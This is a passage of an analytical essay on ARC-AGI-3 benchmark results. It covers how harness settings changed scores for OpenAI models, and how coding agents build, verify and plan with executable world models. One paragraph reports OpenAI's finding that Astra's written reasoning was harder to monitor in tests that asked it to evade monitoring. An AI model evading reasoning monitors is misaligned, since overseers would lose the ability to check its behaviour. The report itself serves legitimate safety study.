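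Scores from this episode have often been compared across different sets of games. ARC Prize's verified score for Sol, 7.8%, comes from the semi-private games, while both 13.3% and 38.3% come from the public ones. OpenAI's post mentions 7.8% near the beginning and 13.3% only later, so readers can easily mistake 7.8% for the "before" figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared 38.3% with both Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is also a semi-private score. On the public games, the two settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, whereas comparing 38.3% with 7.8% suggests a factor of almost five.

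Whether Sol with these settings was better than Opus 5 depends on how the two sets of games compare in difficulty, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about that. In a thread about Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize wrote that it had designed the public games to be easier. In its testing policy, it describes them as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. The available scores for Opus 4.8 and Sol fit the statement in the thread. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and Sol also scored higher on the public games with the official harness. If the ratio between Sol's two scores had stayed the same under the new settings, its 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones, well below Opus 5's score. The ratio may have changed, so this is only a reason to doubt the headline's claim.

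François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the main point of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less even, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. When Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways.

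### Astra's scores in the two harnesses

All the scores in this table are for the semi-private games. The last column gives the difference between the harnesses in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
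| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings and different harnesses. Astra reached 99.9% at high effort. At the same effort setting, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness.

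A score of 99.9% also implies that Astra finished every level. The last level of a nine-level game carries a fifth of that game's weight, so failing it would lower the average over 55 games by 0.36 points. The loss would be larger in a shorter game. At maximum effort the score was 98.6%, so Astra may have left a few levels unfinished.

The scores span 45 points with the Standard harness but little more than three with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The pattern also fits OpenAI's account of Sol. Thinking for longer helps a great deal when a model has to reconstruct the game on every turn, and there is less to reconstruct if the model can return to its earlier conclusions.

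The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize compared the 167 cases, across public and semi-private games, in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses. It reports that the Provider Adapter runs in these cases used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Because the comparison excludes failed runs, which might have run long or ended early, a difference in failure rates can't explain the token savings.

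Small differences in the table mean little because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Repeating the tests would be expensive, because all twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 maximum its policy sets for one run. Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort are therefore not good evidence that it plays better at high effort.

ARC Prize's result on action efficiency comes from the run that scored 98.6%, which used the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. RHAE gives little extra credit for a lead this large, because an agent reaches the RHAE cap with 13% fewer actions than the baseline and earns nothing more for using half as many.

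ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought that even a successful AI system would need much more exploration. ARC Prize gives no comparable figures for the Standard harness, so the 96.0% figure can't be used to judge how efficiently Astra played when it had to rely on its notes.

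### How much was the harness and how much the model

In its announcement, OpenAI published a table comparing Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI said in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which changes two settings, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Fortune (2026) reported both the 99.9% and Astra's lower score with the Standard harness, and quoted OpenAI as saying that "harness, reasoning level and other factors" affect evaluations.

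The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly objected that 99.9% and 7.8% were results of different tests, but its headline overstates the harness's role. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% on the same set of games, a gain of 55 points without the Provider Adapter. When OpenAI gave Sol retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games. These settings raised both models' scores substantially, but only Astra's came close to 100%.

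### The runs with effort set to "none"

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The Next Web concluded that the scaffolding had outperformed the reasoning setting. This is right as a comparison of scores, but it doesn't show which part of the scaffolding was responsible.

The 61.5-point gap between the two harnesses at the "none" setting cannot be used as evidence for the value of hidden reasoning, because ARC Prize does not say what the harness preserved at that setting. "None" appears to tell the model to answer without private reasoning. If Astra did no private reasoning, there was none to retain, and something else must have caused the gap. Compaction may have preserved some trace of early observations that truncation deletes, or Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies and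 the Provider Adapter preserved more of them. If the setting does permit a small amount of private reasoning, retaining it could also explain the gap.

The result with the Standard harness is odder still. Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and only 17.5% at "low", although more effort brought higher scores everywhere else in that column. The difference of 17.7 points is worth nearly ten complete games. To see whether it could be luck, suppose that each game were all or nothing, which would make the scores vary as much as possible from run to run. If the results of the 55 games were independent of one another, the standard error of the difference between the two runs would be about

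$$\sqrt{\frac{0.352 \times 0.648 + 0.175 \times 0.825}{55}} \approx 0.082$$

or 8.2 points. The observed difference is more than twice that, even under the assumption most favourable to chance. Luck is possible but not likely.

A better explanation may be that the Standard harness keeps Astra's replies but discards its private thinking. At "low", Astra can think briefly in private and then reply with a move and a short comment. The next turn then begins with almost nothing, as it did for earlier models that replied with only an action. At "none", Astra may do its thinking in the reply, where the harness keeps it. This explanation also fits the gap between the harnesses at "low", which is the largest in the table. It fits the $49,791 bill at "none" too, the highest of all twelve, since long replies cost money to write and again to reread on each later turn.

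This explanation of the anomaly is a guess until someone compares the replies. If it is right, the replays of public games at "none" should contain longer and fuller notes than those at "low".

### What outsiders can read of the best runs

ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced each of the four notes it printed, but it introduces them as notes that Astra chose to carry forward, and it describes the Standard harness the same way. Astra needs such notes less with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its private reasoning. The printed notes therefore probably come from Standard runs, which scored at most 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter runs, which scored 96.7% or more, an unknown share of what the model knew about the game was hidden.

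Astra may have used the same shorthand in its private reasoning during the better runs. It may also have reasoned in ordinary sentences, or left much of the game's logic unwritten and worked it out again from the screen at each move. The scores are compatible with all three possibilities. The visible comments in a Provider Adapter replay might offer hints, but Astra could write brief comments even if it had a detailed model of the game.

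Access to the private text would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and partly to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. (How closely any such text matches the computation inside the network is a further problem.)

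At high effort, Astra finished every level with the Provider Adapter but scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. Most of its failures with the Standard harness therefore do not show that the games were too hard for it. Its notes were dense, but even with the screens still in view, they did not preserve enough of what it had learned. The missing information may have been rules, old observations or the reasons behind a plan. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same public games might show which.

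Since September, other models have caught up with Astra's score. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 72.44%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had 10.05%. The list gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Its entry for GPT-6, the family that includes Astra, is 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result rather than the 62.7% from the Standard harness. The other scores above 96% may well come from similar runs, in which case those models also carried forward more than their visible notes.

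## Writing the rules as a program and checking it against the record

GPT-6 Astra could change the meaning of a symbol in the middle of a game because only Astra had to read its notes. A program allows less freedom because it returns a definite prediction for any state and action, and a computer can compare that prediction with what happened in the game.

Language models were already writing such programs in 2024. In WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, a language model writes Python functions for an environment's transitions and rewards, plans with them, and repairs them when an observation contradicts them. Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Twin* that WorldCoder's programs must fit every observation so far and also contain some route to a reward. The second condition gives an agent something to try even if it has never won anything, and a failed attempt gives it a new observation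 to fit. In Code World Models, also from 2024, by Dainese and colleagues, a language model generates and repairs the code, guided by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores more promising branches in more depth.

### Rodionov's agent

Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, adapted this approach to ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026 in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. His agent is OpenAI's Codex, which can edit and run files. A simple script starts the game, sends Codex standard prompts and resets the level after a game over, but knows nothing about any particular game. Codex begins with blank templates and has to fill in four parts:

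- The transition engine is the agent's version of the transition function. It also reports whether the game continues, the level is complete or the game is over.
- State reconstruction works out the state at the start of a level from the first picture.
- The renderer draws the 64 by 64 picture that a given state should produce.
- The planner looks for a sequence of actions that completes the level according to the engine.

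Replay verification tests the first three parts together. If $I$ is the state reconstruction, $\hat{T}$ the engine and $\hat{g}$ the renderer, the program computes

$$\hat{s}_0 = I(\omega_0), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \hat{T}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

from the first picture $\omega_0$ and the recorded actions $a_t$. It passes if $\hat{g}(\hat{s}_t) = \omega_t$ for every step of every recorded attempt, cell for cell. The program sees only the first picture of an attempt and has to derive all the later states itself. It can therefore carry forward a variable that no picture shows, but an early mistake will usually spoil the later predictions too.

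A program could reproduce the recorded pictures by looking them up, without containing any rules, just as a table of move sequences can predict tic-tac-toe boards. Rodionov forbids this in the prompts. Codex may patch a detail of a picture that it can't explain, but the verifier then prints a warning, and Rodionov instructs Codex to treat the patch as a sign of a missing rule.

Another tool carries out a plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction. Codex could bypass this tool and play directly. The script also repeatedly prompts Codex to simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. Rodionov describes this as a practical substitute for minimum description length, since the system does not measure description length.

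With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it finished eight and scored 41.29%. The results were very uneven. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on FT09, while GPT-5.5 scored 57.80% on it and spent 1,586 actions on the first level of DC22 without completing it. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program too early and then keeps refining it instead of looking for alternatives.

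Outages and usage limits cut short seven of the GPT-5.5 runs. Rodionov kept their partial scores because runs that go badly tend to last longer and are more likely to be interrupted, so restarting them would have inflated the average. He discarded earlier results from a setup that gave agents access to information they were not supposed to have. Later papers list the GPT-5.5 agent at about 63.7% with 14 finished games, which appears to be a different run.

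### Repairing a program after a failed prediction

Suppose one tile in column 4 of the 10-by-10 board reverses all later moves without changing its appearance. The figure starts in column 6 of the same row, and the player presses left four times. The agent's program has the ordinary rule that pressing left moves the figure one column left, so it predicts column 3 after the third press, but the record shows column 5.

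The agent could repair the program by adding a special case for this tile, where pressing left moves the figure one column right. Or it could add a hidden variable, `reversed`, which becomes true when the figure reaches the tile and reverses every move after that.

| Press | Starts in column | Original program | With special case | With `reversed` | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
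| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

After three presses, both repairs pass replay verification. Only the program with `reversed` predicts the fourth. Its engine might look like this:

```python
STEP = {"left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0), "up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1)}

def engine(state, action):
    dx, dy = STEP[action]
    if state["reversed"]:
        dx, dy = -dx, -dy
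    x = min(max(state["x"] + dx, 1), 10)
    y = min(max(state["y"] + dy, 1), 10)
    touched = state["reversed"] or (x, y) == state["tile"]
    return {**state, "x": x, "y": y, "reversed": touched}
```

The second and fourth presses start from identical pictures but have different results, so no function of the current picture alone can predict both. Skoutnev and colleagues ask their agent for this kind of function, which takes a picture and an action and returns the next picture. In a game like this one, the function would have to keep some memory between calls.

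An agent could add another special case for the fourth press and pass replay again. Each reversed move would need a new exception, whereas `reversed` covers them all, so a preference for short programs helps here. But even the program with `reversed` goes beyond the evidence, because it also reverses up and down and gives a second visit to the tile no effect. The player could test the first of these rules by pressing up.

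Similar repairs occurred in real games. *Tycho* describes a run of TU93 in which the program predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's cell because the patrol would move away. The player survived, but only because the patrol exploded on contact. Checking only for survival would have missed the error, but the picture revealed it. After the repair, the program reproduced all 168 recorded transitions and found a 12-action route that completed the level.

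In KA59, the agent found a mistake in its program even though the program agreed with everything on record. The program had pistons that always extended downward, but it could reach only 6,888 states on level 6, and none of them won the level. The agent guessed from the pistons' positions that they extend away from the surface they are attached to. The first move of its new plan confirmed the direction, and a later move confirmed that a piston could carry a piece through a barrier. The agent completed the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

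A program with general rules can also combine them. In TR87, the player translates rows of symbols using rules shown on the screen. Level 4 requires two translations in succession, level 5 lets the player edit the rules, and level 6 requires both. The agent had kept extending one program instead of writing a new one for each level, and on level 6 it finished in 24 actions, against a human baseline of 146. (TR87 was one of five games that Tycho's developers used while building their system.)

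### Text, code, simplification and verification compared

These examples show that a program can help, but not that an agent needs one. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, took his agent apart to find out which components mattered. He compared four variants, each of which adds something to the one before:

- The text variant has to keep a written description of the game, but no lasting program.
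- The executable variant also has to maintain a program and a planner, and can organise them however it likes.
- The simplification variant also receives prompts to simplify: one at a time early in the game, and later three for the model and one for the planner whenever Codex hands back control.
- The verification variant also has to use the four-part structure, and receives templates, replay tools and instructions to run the verifiers after every change.

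All four variants had the same access to files, Python and the game. Rodionov ran each variant with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two effort settings, high and xhigh, once on each of the 25 public games, for a total of 400 runs. This time, if a run failed beyond recovery, he repeated the whole set of 25. This happened once.

The table gives the average score in percent, followed by the number of levels left unfinished out of 183.

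| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The model and its effort setting affected the score more than the variant did. Averaged over the four variants, the score rose from 34.36% with the weakest combination of model and effort to 72.52% with the strongest, while the best and worst variants within a combination were 5 to 14 points apart. Requiring the model to maintain a program did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the text variant beat the executable one by 7.69 points at high effort and 2.81 at xhigh. Rodionov thinks that building a simulator took effort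 away from solving the game.

Simplification scored higher than the executable variant in every setting except the weakest, where it scored 2.94 points lower. Constantly rewriting the rules may hurt an agent that hasn't yet found a stable set. Verification scored highest in all four settings, leading simplification by 0.62 to 8.56 points.

Verification was also expensive. Rodionov measured resource use in "cost tokens", which weight each kind of token by its price. A token of output counts as one, a token of new input as a sixth, and a token of input that the provider has already stored as a sixtieth. These are the totals for 25 games, rounded to the nearest million:

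| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 81 | 66 | 127 | 148 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 98 | 104 | 177 | 204 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 63 | 54 | 138 | 205 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 68 | 74 | 163 | 222 |

The verification variant used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many cost tokens as the text variant. The executable variant used about as many as the text variant, so most of the increase came from simplifying and checking programs.

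### How much the comparison can settle

With one run per game, a single bad run can distort the average. The verification variant with GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 4.76% on R11L, although the same variant had scored 85.93% there at the lower effort setting. If it had scored 85.93% again, its average would have been 3.2 points higher, more than its 2.27-point lead over text.

Rodionov's scores for individual games show how uncertain these comparisons are. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, verification did better than text on ten games, worse on ten and equally well on five. The standard error of the average difference is about 7.5 points, so verification's 2.27-point lead is very weak evidence by itself. At high effort, text's 7.69-point lead over the executable variant has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so it could also be due to chance.

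Verification's consistency is better evidence than the size of its lead. If all four variants were equally good and the four settings independent, verification would come first every time with a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256}$$

Verification probably helps, but Rodionov's design can't show which part of it does, because the verification variant received the replay tools, fixed structure and templates together. He also did not test verification without simplification. His comparison of text and code is limited too, because the text variant could write and run small programs at any time and reuse code from earlier in the conversation. The comparison shows that an agent can do well without having to maintain a simulator, but not that it can do well without code.

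Rodionov compared text and verification again with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a slightly improved setup. At xhigh effort, verification completed all 183 levels and scored 98.97%, while text missed five levels and scored 92.34%. At max effort, both completed every level, and verification scored 98.77% to text's 95.97%. Verification took 7,758 actions and text took 10,111, while the human baselines total 17,135. Verification used 3.4 times as many cost tokens as text.

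Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games with ARC Prize's official harness, and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Most of the gain from 38.3% to 96% therefore doesn't require a lasting simulator or formal replay checks. Codex gave Sol files, Python and one continuous conversation for each game, and the instruction to write down the rules may also have helped.

All these games were public before Sol was released. Rodionov removed the names of the benchmark and the games from everything the agent could see, but he warns that Sol could still have recognised a game from its pictures. Skoutnev and colleagues are less concerned, because they date the end of Sol's training data to February 2026, a month before the games appeared. Only tests on unpublished games could show whether the scores would be as high on games Sol had not seen in training.

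### Keeping track of what the program leaves open

A program has to give one answer even when the evidence supports several. In the reversing-tile example, the code treats vertical moves as reversed, although nobody has tried one. OPINE-World, by Courtis and colleagues, keeps a record of such gaps alongside the program. The record consists of a description in ordinary language, which can include half-formed explanations and open questions, and statistics about how each type of object responds to each action.

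For a given type of object, action and context, let $C(e)$ be the number of times effect $e$ has occurred, $n$ the total number of observations and $m$ the number of possible effects. OPINE-World estimates the probability of each effect and calculates the remaining uncertainty $\eta$ from the entropy $H$:

$$\hat{q}(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n}, \qquad \eta = \frac{H(\hat{q})}{\log m}$$

In the tile example, pressing left moved the figure left twice and right twice. If these are the only possible effects, each has an estimated probability of 1/2, and $\eta$ has its maximum value of 1. In a deterministic game, such a mixture suggests that the agent has overlooked a variable. Splitting the presses into those before and after the figure touched the tile gives two groups, each with consistent results. In each group, the estimated probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and $\eta$ falls to about 0.81. It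 is still high only because each group has two observations, and it would fall further if more presses in each group had the same result.

OPINE-World passes the most confusing mixtures to the agent writing the program and directs the playing agent to actions with sparse or conflicting evidence. Using Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 78.4% on the public games and completed 160 levels. Without the statistics, it scored 58.2% and completed 126. The difference is about twice its standard error, even before accounting for both versions having played the same games. In DC22 and G50T, the version without statistics repeated similar actions and never tested the interaction it needed to understand. Replay verification can't detect this failure because the record doesn't include mechanisms the agent has never triggered.

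The written description helped too, though Courtis and colleagues tested this in detail only on G50T. With it, the system needed fewer actions, rewrites and tokens early in the game. The description preserved the evidence for a rule and the explanations that had already failed, which the code alone did not. They also found that forcing the program into a neat structure could be harmful. When every rule had to belong to one type of object, predictions of unseen moves got worse, since many effects depend on several objects at once.

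Skoutnev and colleagues describe OPINE-World as unsuitable for games with hidden state. However, in the later version of the OPINE-World paper, the program can keep a history, so it can represent any hidden variable that the agent can work out from the record, which would include one like `reversed`.

*Tycho* deals with uncertainty inside the program by letting the renderer leave cells blank. In TU93, for example, a bar of 64 cells shows how much of a hidden move budget remains. If the budget is $M$ moves, then after $n$ moves the bar has

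$$p_n = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{64(M-n)}{M}\right)$$

lit cells. A drop from 64 to 63 after one move fits any budget from 43 to 127. If the bar shows 61 after the second, the range narrows to 43 to 51. A program that had to match every cell might fail replay because of this bar even if it handled everything else correctly. In one run, Tycho's program left the uncertain part of the display blank and still found a 13-action route to the goal. The disadvantage is that a blank cell can also hide a mistake, so Tycho reports how much of the picture each program predicts.

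### When an accurate program is worth its cost

Tycho's main experiment tested who should build the program and when. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games under four policies. In the first, the player had no separate world-model program. In the second, the player wrote the program itself. In the third, the player asked a second agent, the builder, to write it. In the fourth, the builder was called automatically whenever the program failed a check. The builder could give advice, but only the player could act.

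| Policy | Score | Levels completed | Program ran before action | Correct predictions when it ran | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.07% | 157 | – | – | $5,660 |
| Player writes it | 85.36% | 162 | 89.3% | 13.9% | $7,270 |
| Builder on request | 88.49% | 166 | 83.5% | 16.2% | $5,780 |
| Builder called automatically | 83.07% | 162 | 52.0% | 88.1% | $8,030 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate predictions, but scored lower than the other two policies that used a program. *Tycho* concludes that accurate predictions of the next picture do not ensure good play. The figures support this, but less strongly than they seem to. The automatically repaired programs could run before only about half the moves, so their 88.1% accuracy covers a smaller share of the game. Frequent repairs also quickly used up the allowed calls to the language model, and several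 runs stopped when they reached that limit. When the developers resampled the games, the difference between automatic repair and building on request ranged from 6.7 points in favour of automatic repair to 16.4 points against it. Only the advantage of building on request over having no program was clearly positive.

The programs of the two better policies correctly predicted fewer than one move in six. Either the player relied on them only when they happened to be right, or it benefited from something else, such as the thinking that went into writing them. Tycho's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

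Knowing the goal matters as much as knowing the mechanics. In SK48, the builder working on request repeatedly reported a simulator that reproduced all the observed moves, but nothing had yet shown how to win the level. The player guessed one goal after another from a picture at the edge of the screen, and the simulator produced a long plan for each guess. After 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions, the player had not completed any levels. Replay couldn't show that a guessed goal was wrong, because a record that contains no win fits many goals. Yet under automatic repair, which did worse overall, the agent completed all eight levels of the same game.

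Twin makes replay verification compulsory. Its harness refuses to send any action to the game until the program reproduces every recorded transition. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin completed 179 of 183 levels and scored 93.3%, compared with 61.1% for Sol in an ordinary coding harness. Rodionov's text variant, however, reached 92.34% with the same model at xhigh effort and no required program, and his verification variant reached 98.97% without forcing Codex to run the checks. How much a checked program seems to add therefore depends heavily on what the agent without one has to work with. (Skoutnev and colleagues also give 7.8% as Sol's score without a harness, and Courtis and colleagues give 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Both are scores on the semi-private games, which makes the improvements look larger than they were.)

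With stronger models, Tycho's policy of building on request reached 100.00% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels in 7,766 actions, and by the end its program reproduced the recorded moves exactly on 182 of them. Claude Opus 5 needed only 6,641 actions, even though it called the builder 130 times to Sol's 660 and its final program was exact on just 150 levels. Opus 5 must have played at least some of the other 33 levels well using knowledge that was not in that program.

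## Building planners and other tools

An accurate program predicts what each key press would do, but the agent still needs a planner to choose which keys to press.

### Searching a learned model

Many agents use breadth-first search. It looks at every state the player can reach in one move, then at every new state within two moves, and so on, so the first solution it finds is also a shortest one. For the 10-by-10 board with the reversing tile, a planner can call the `engine` function from the earlier example:

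```python
from collections import deque

def key(state):
    return state["x"], state["y"], state["reversed"]

def plan(start, is_won):
    queue = deque([(start, [])])
    seen = {key(start)}
    while queue:
        state, path = queue.popleft()
        if is_won(state):
            return path
        for action in STEP:
            following = engine(state, action)
            if key(following) not in seen:
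                seen.add(key(following))
                queue.append((following, path + [action]))
    return None
```

Suppose the figure starts in column 6 of row 5, the tile is in column 4 of that row, and the player wins by reaching column 3 of the same row. The search runs as follows:

1. One key press leads to four new states, one for each direction.
2. Two key presses make 16 sequences, but many of them end in the same place and four return to the start. The search adds only eight new states. In one of them, the figure is on the tile and `reversed` is true.
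3. From that state, pressing right moves the figure left into column 3. The planner returns "left, left, right".

The search stays small because `seen` stops it from exploring any state twice. With 100 positions and two values of `reversed`, there are at most 200 states, and trying four keys in each takes at most 800 calls to the engine. A planner that checked every sequence of 12 moves separately would have to check $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, sequences.

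A planner can return a plan that fails if its list of variables is incomplete. If the program lacked `reversed`, the search would return "left, left, left", and the third press would move the figure away from the goal.

Each moving piece or switch added to a game multiplies the number of possible states. Two figures on a board of 100 cells have 10,000 joint positions, and each switch that can be on or off doubles the total. In the game M0R0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that wrote transition functions for this game, added a variable when a later level introduced a switch, and ran breadth-first search over the blocks' joint positions. It found routes of more than 50 actions. With four choices at each step, about $10^{30}$ sequences of 50 actions are possible.

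### How errors accumulate

If each predicted step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that a plan of $n$ steps is right throughout is $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$,

$$0.98^{12} \approx 0.78, \qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so a program that is wrong about one step in fifty gets a 12-step plan wholly right about 78% of the time and a 50-step plan about 36% of the time.

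In a deterministic game, errors are rarely independent. A wrong rule fails every time its case comes up and does no harm otherwise, so some long plans are safe and some short ones are certain to fail. A planner that searches for the shortest route tends to choose plans that fail. Suppose the program leaves out a wall that has a gap at its far end. The real route goes a long way round through the gap, but the planner returns a two-move route through the missing wall because it is shorter, and that route doesn't work.

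Other errors affect almost every step. In M0R0, the key that brings the two blocks together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the direction switches back on level 6. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows three runs with Claude Opus 5 through this game. In all three, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. Replaying the record of level 4 couldn't have revealed the mistake because the direction was correct on that level. In two runs, the agent then made the direction a parameter that it had to set for each level. On level 6, it tried both values and found the correct one within a few actions. In the third run, it only changed the stored value, which was wrong again on level 6.

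Agents therefore compare predictions with observations as they act. Checking after every action lets an agent stop at the first wrong prediction and plan again from the state it actually reached, whereas an agent that commits to 20 actions at once may waste up to 19 more after that point, each of which counts against its score. At 98% accuracy per step, all 20 predictions are correct only about 67% of the time.

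Rodionov's agent had a tool that stopped a plan when a prediction failed. PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues built at Duke University, lets the agent submit up to 20 actions and simply carries them out in order. The prompt advises the agent to submit one or two actions when testing a new idea and longer lists for sequences that have already worked.

### Astra's programs for TU93

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code in a sandbox. For each game, Astra wrote tools, including board parsers, models of the game state, search algorithms and planners. In longer runs, it wrote small software libraries for a single game.

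ARC Prize's example is TU93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. It describes four programs in this order:

- `maze_solver.py` handled navigation.
- `combat_solver.py` added the rules of combat.
- `patrol_solver.py` modelled the moving patrols.
- `sync_state.py` checked Astra's predictions against what it observed.

Astra started with navigation. ARC Prize describes the combat and patrol programs as later additions but doesn't say when Astra wrote `sync_state.py`, which would have been useful from the start.

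The sequence makes sense if each program had to keep track of more than the one before. In a plain maze, the player's position is enough. Once the player can defeat guards, a planner also has to track which guards are left, and if there are patrols, it has to track each one's position and direction. In a hypothetical maze with 100 cells, three guards raise the number of states from 100 to 800, and a patrol that walks a six-step loop raises it to 4,800. A computer can search that many states almost instantly, but searching them in written notes would be tedious.

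ARC Prize did not print the code, so this reading rests on file names and one-line descriptions, which don't show whether `patrol_solver.py` built on the two earlier solvers or replaced them. ARC Prize also gives no score for Astra in PRO-LONG. It warns that results there reflect the model and its tools together, whereas its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Astra had already scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter and no code tools, so it could win most games without programs like these.

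### What PRO-LONG supplied

PRO-LONG adds only a complete log of the game to an ordinary coding agent. After every action, the harness appends the action, the level, the score, the agent's short plan and the resulting board to a text file, and it never summarises or deletes anything. The agent finds what it needs with text searches or Python, even though the log of a single game can exceed 320,000 lines.

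The prompt is only about 30 lines long, but it contains hints that ARC Prize's own prompt does not. It labels the keys as up, down, left and right, and states that a higher score means a completed level and that most games limit the number of steps. It also suggests dividing the board into connected shapes and forming hypotheses about which shapes are the player, the walls and the goals.

The models added the simulators, search algorithms and replay checks themselves. The prompt does not ask for them, and the harness includes no templates for them. One agent wrote its own replay verification script, `regress.py`, whereas Rodionov had to prescribe replay verification. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm that any coding model will have had in its training data, so the agent's own contribution was deciding to use it and writing a description of the game for it to search. If ARC Prize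 used the published prompt, the same is true of Astra's TU93 programs.

Fox and colleagues measured the log's effect by running the same coding agents with and without it on the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it, over five runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 also improved. Across the three models, the gains ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points and averaged 18.0. The action limit lowered all these scores, since the human baselines average about 685 actions per game.

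With a limit of 2,000 actions, Fable 5 averaged 94.6%. Its better-known score of 97.4% uses the higher of two results for each game, except for some games that it played only once. A complete second run could have raised that score further. The 94.6% average is fairer to compare with other agents' single runs.

The token savings also depend on the comparison. With GPT-5.5 and a 500-action limit, PRO-LONG used 5.8 times fewer tokens than Rodionov's earlier agent, weighting each kind of token by its price, but scored 3.9 points lower. With Fable 5, it used 4.2 times fewer than Schema, a harness in which the agent must maintain a step function, test it against the record and plan by breadth-first search. PRO-LONG's best-of-two score was 82.1%, compared with 84.4% for Schema. The 4.2 figure counts only the better run of each game, because Schema's developers released logs only for those runs.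 Counting both of PRO-LONG's runs reduces it to 2.0.

### Programs that agents write and abandon

PRO-LONG's agents did better when they could run code over the log, but keeping that code hardly helped. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, then Python to 38.3%, and then the ability to write and edit files to the full 41.2%. When Fox and colleagues deleted all the agent's own files after every call, the score fell by only half a point, well within the margin of error. The agent could apparently use the log to rebuild what it had worked out in code.

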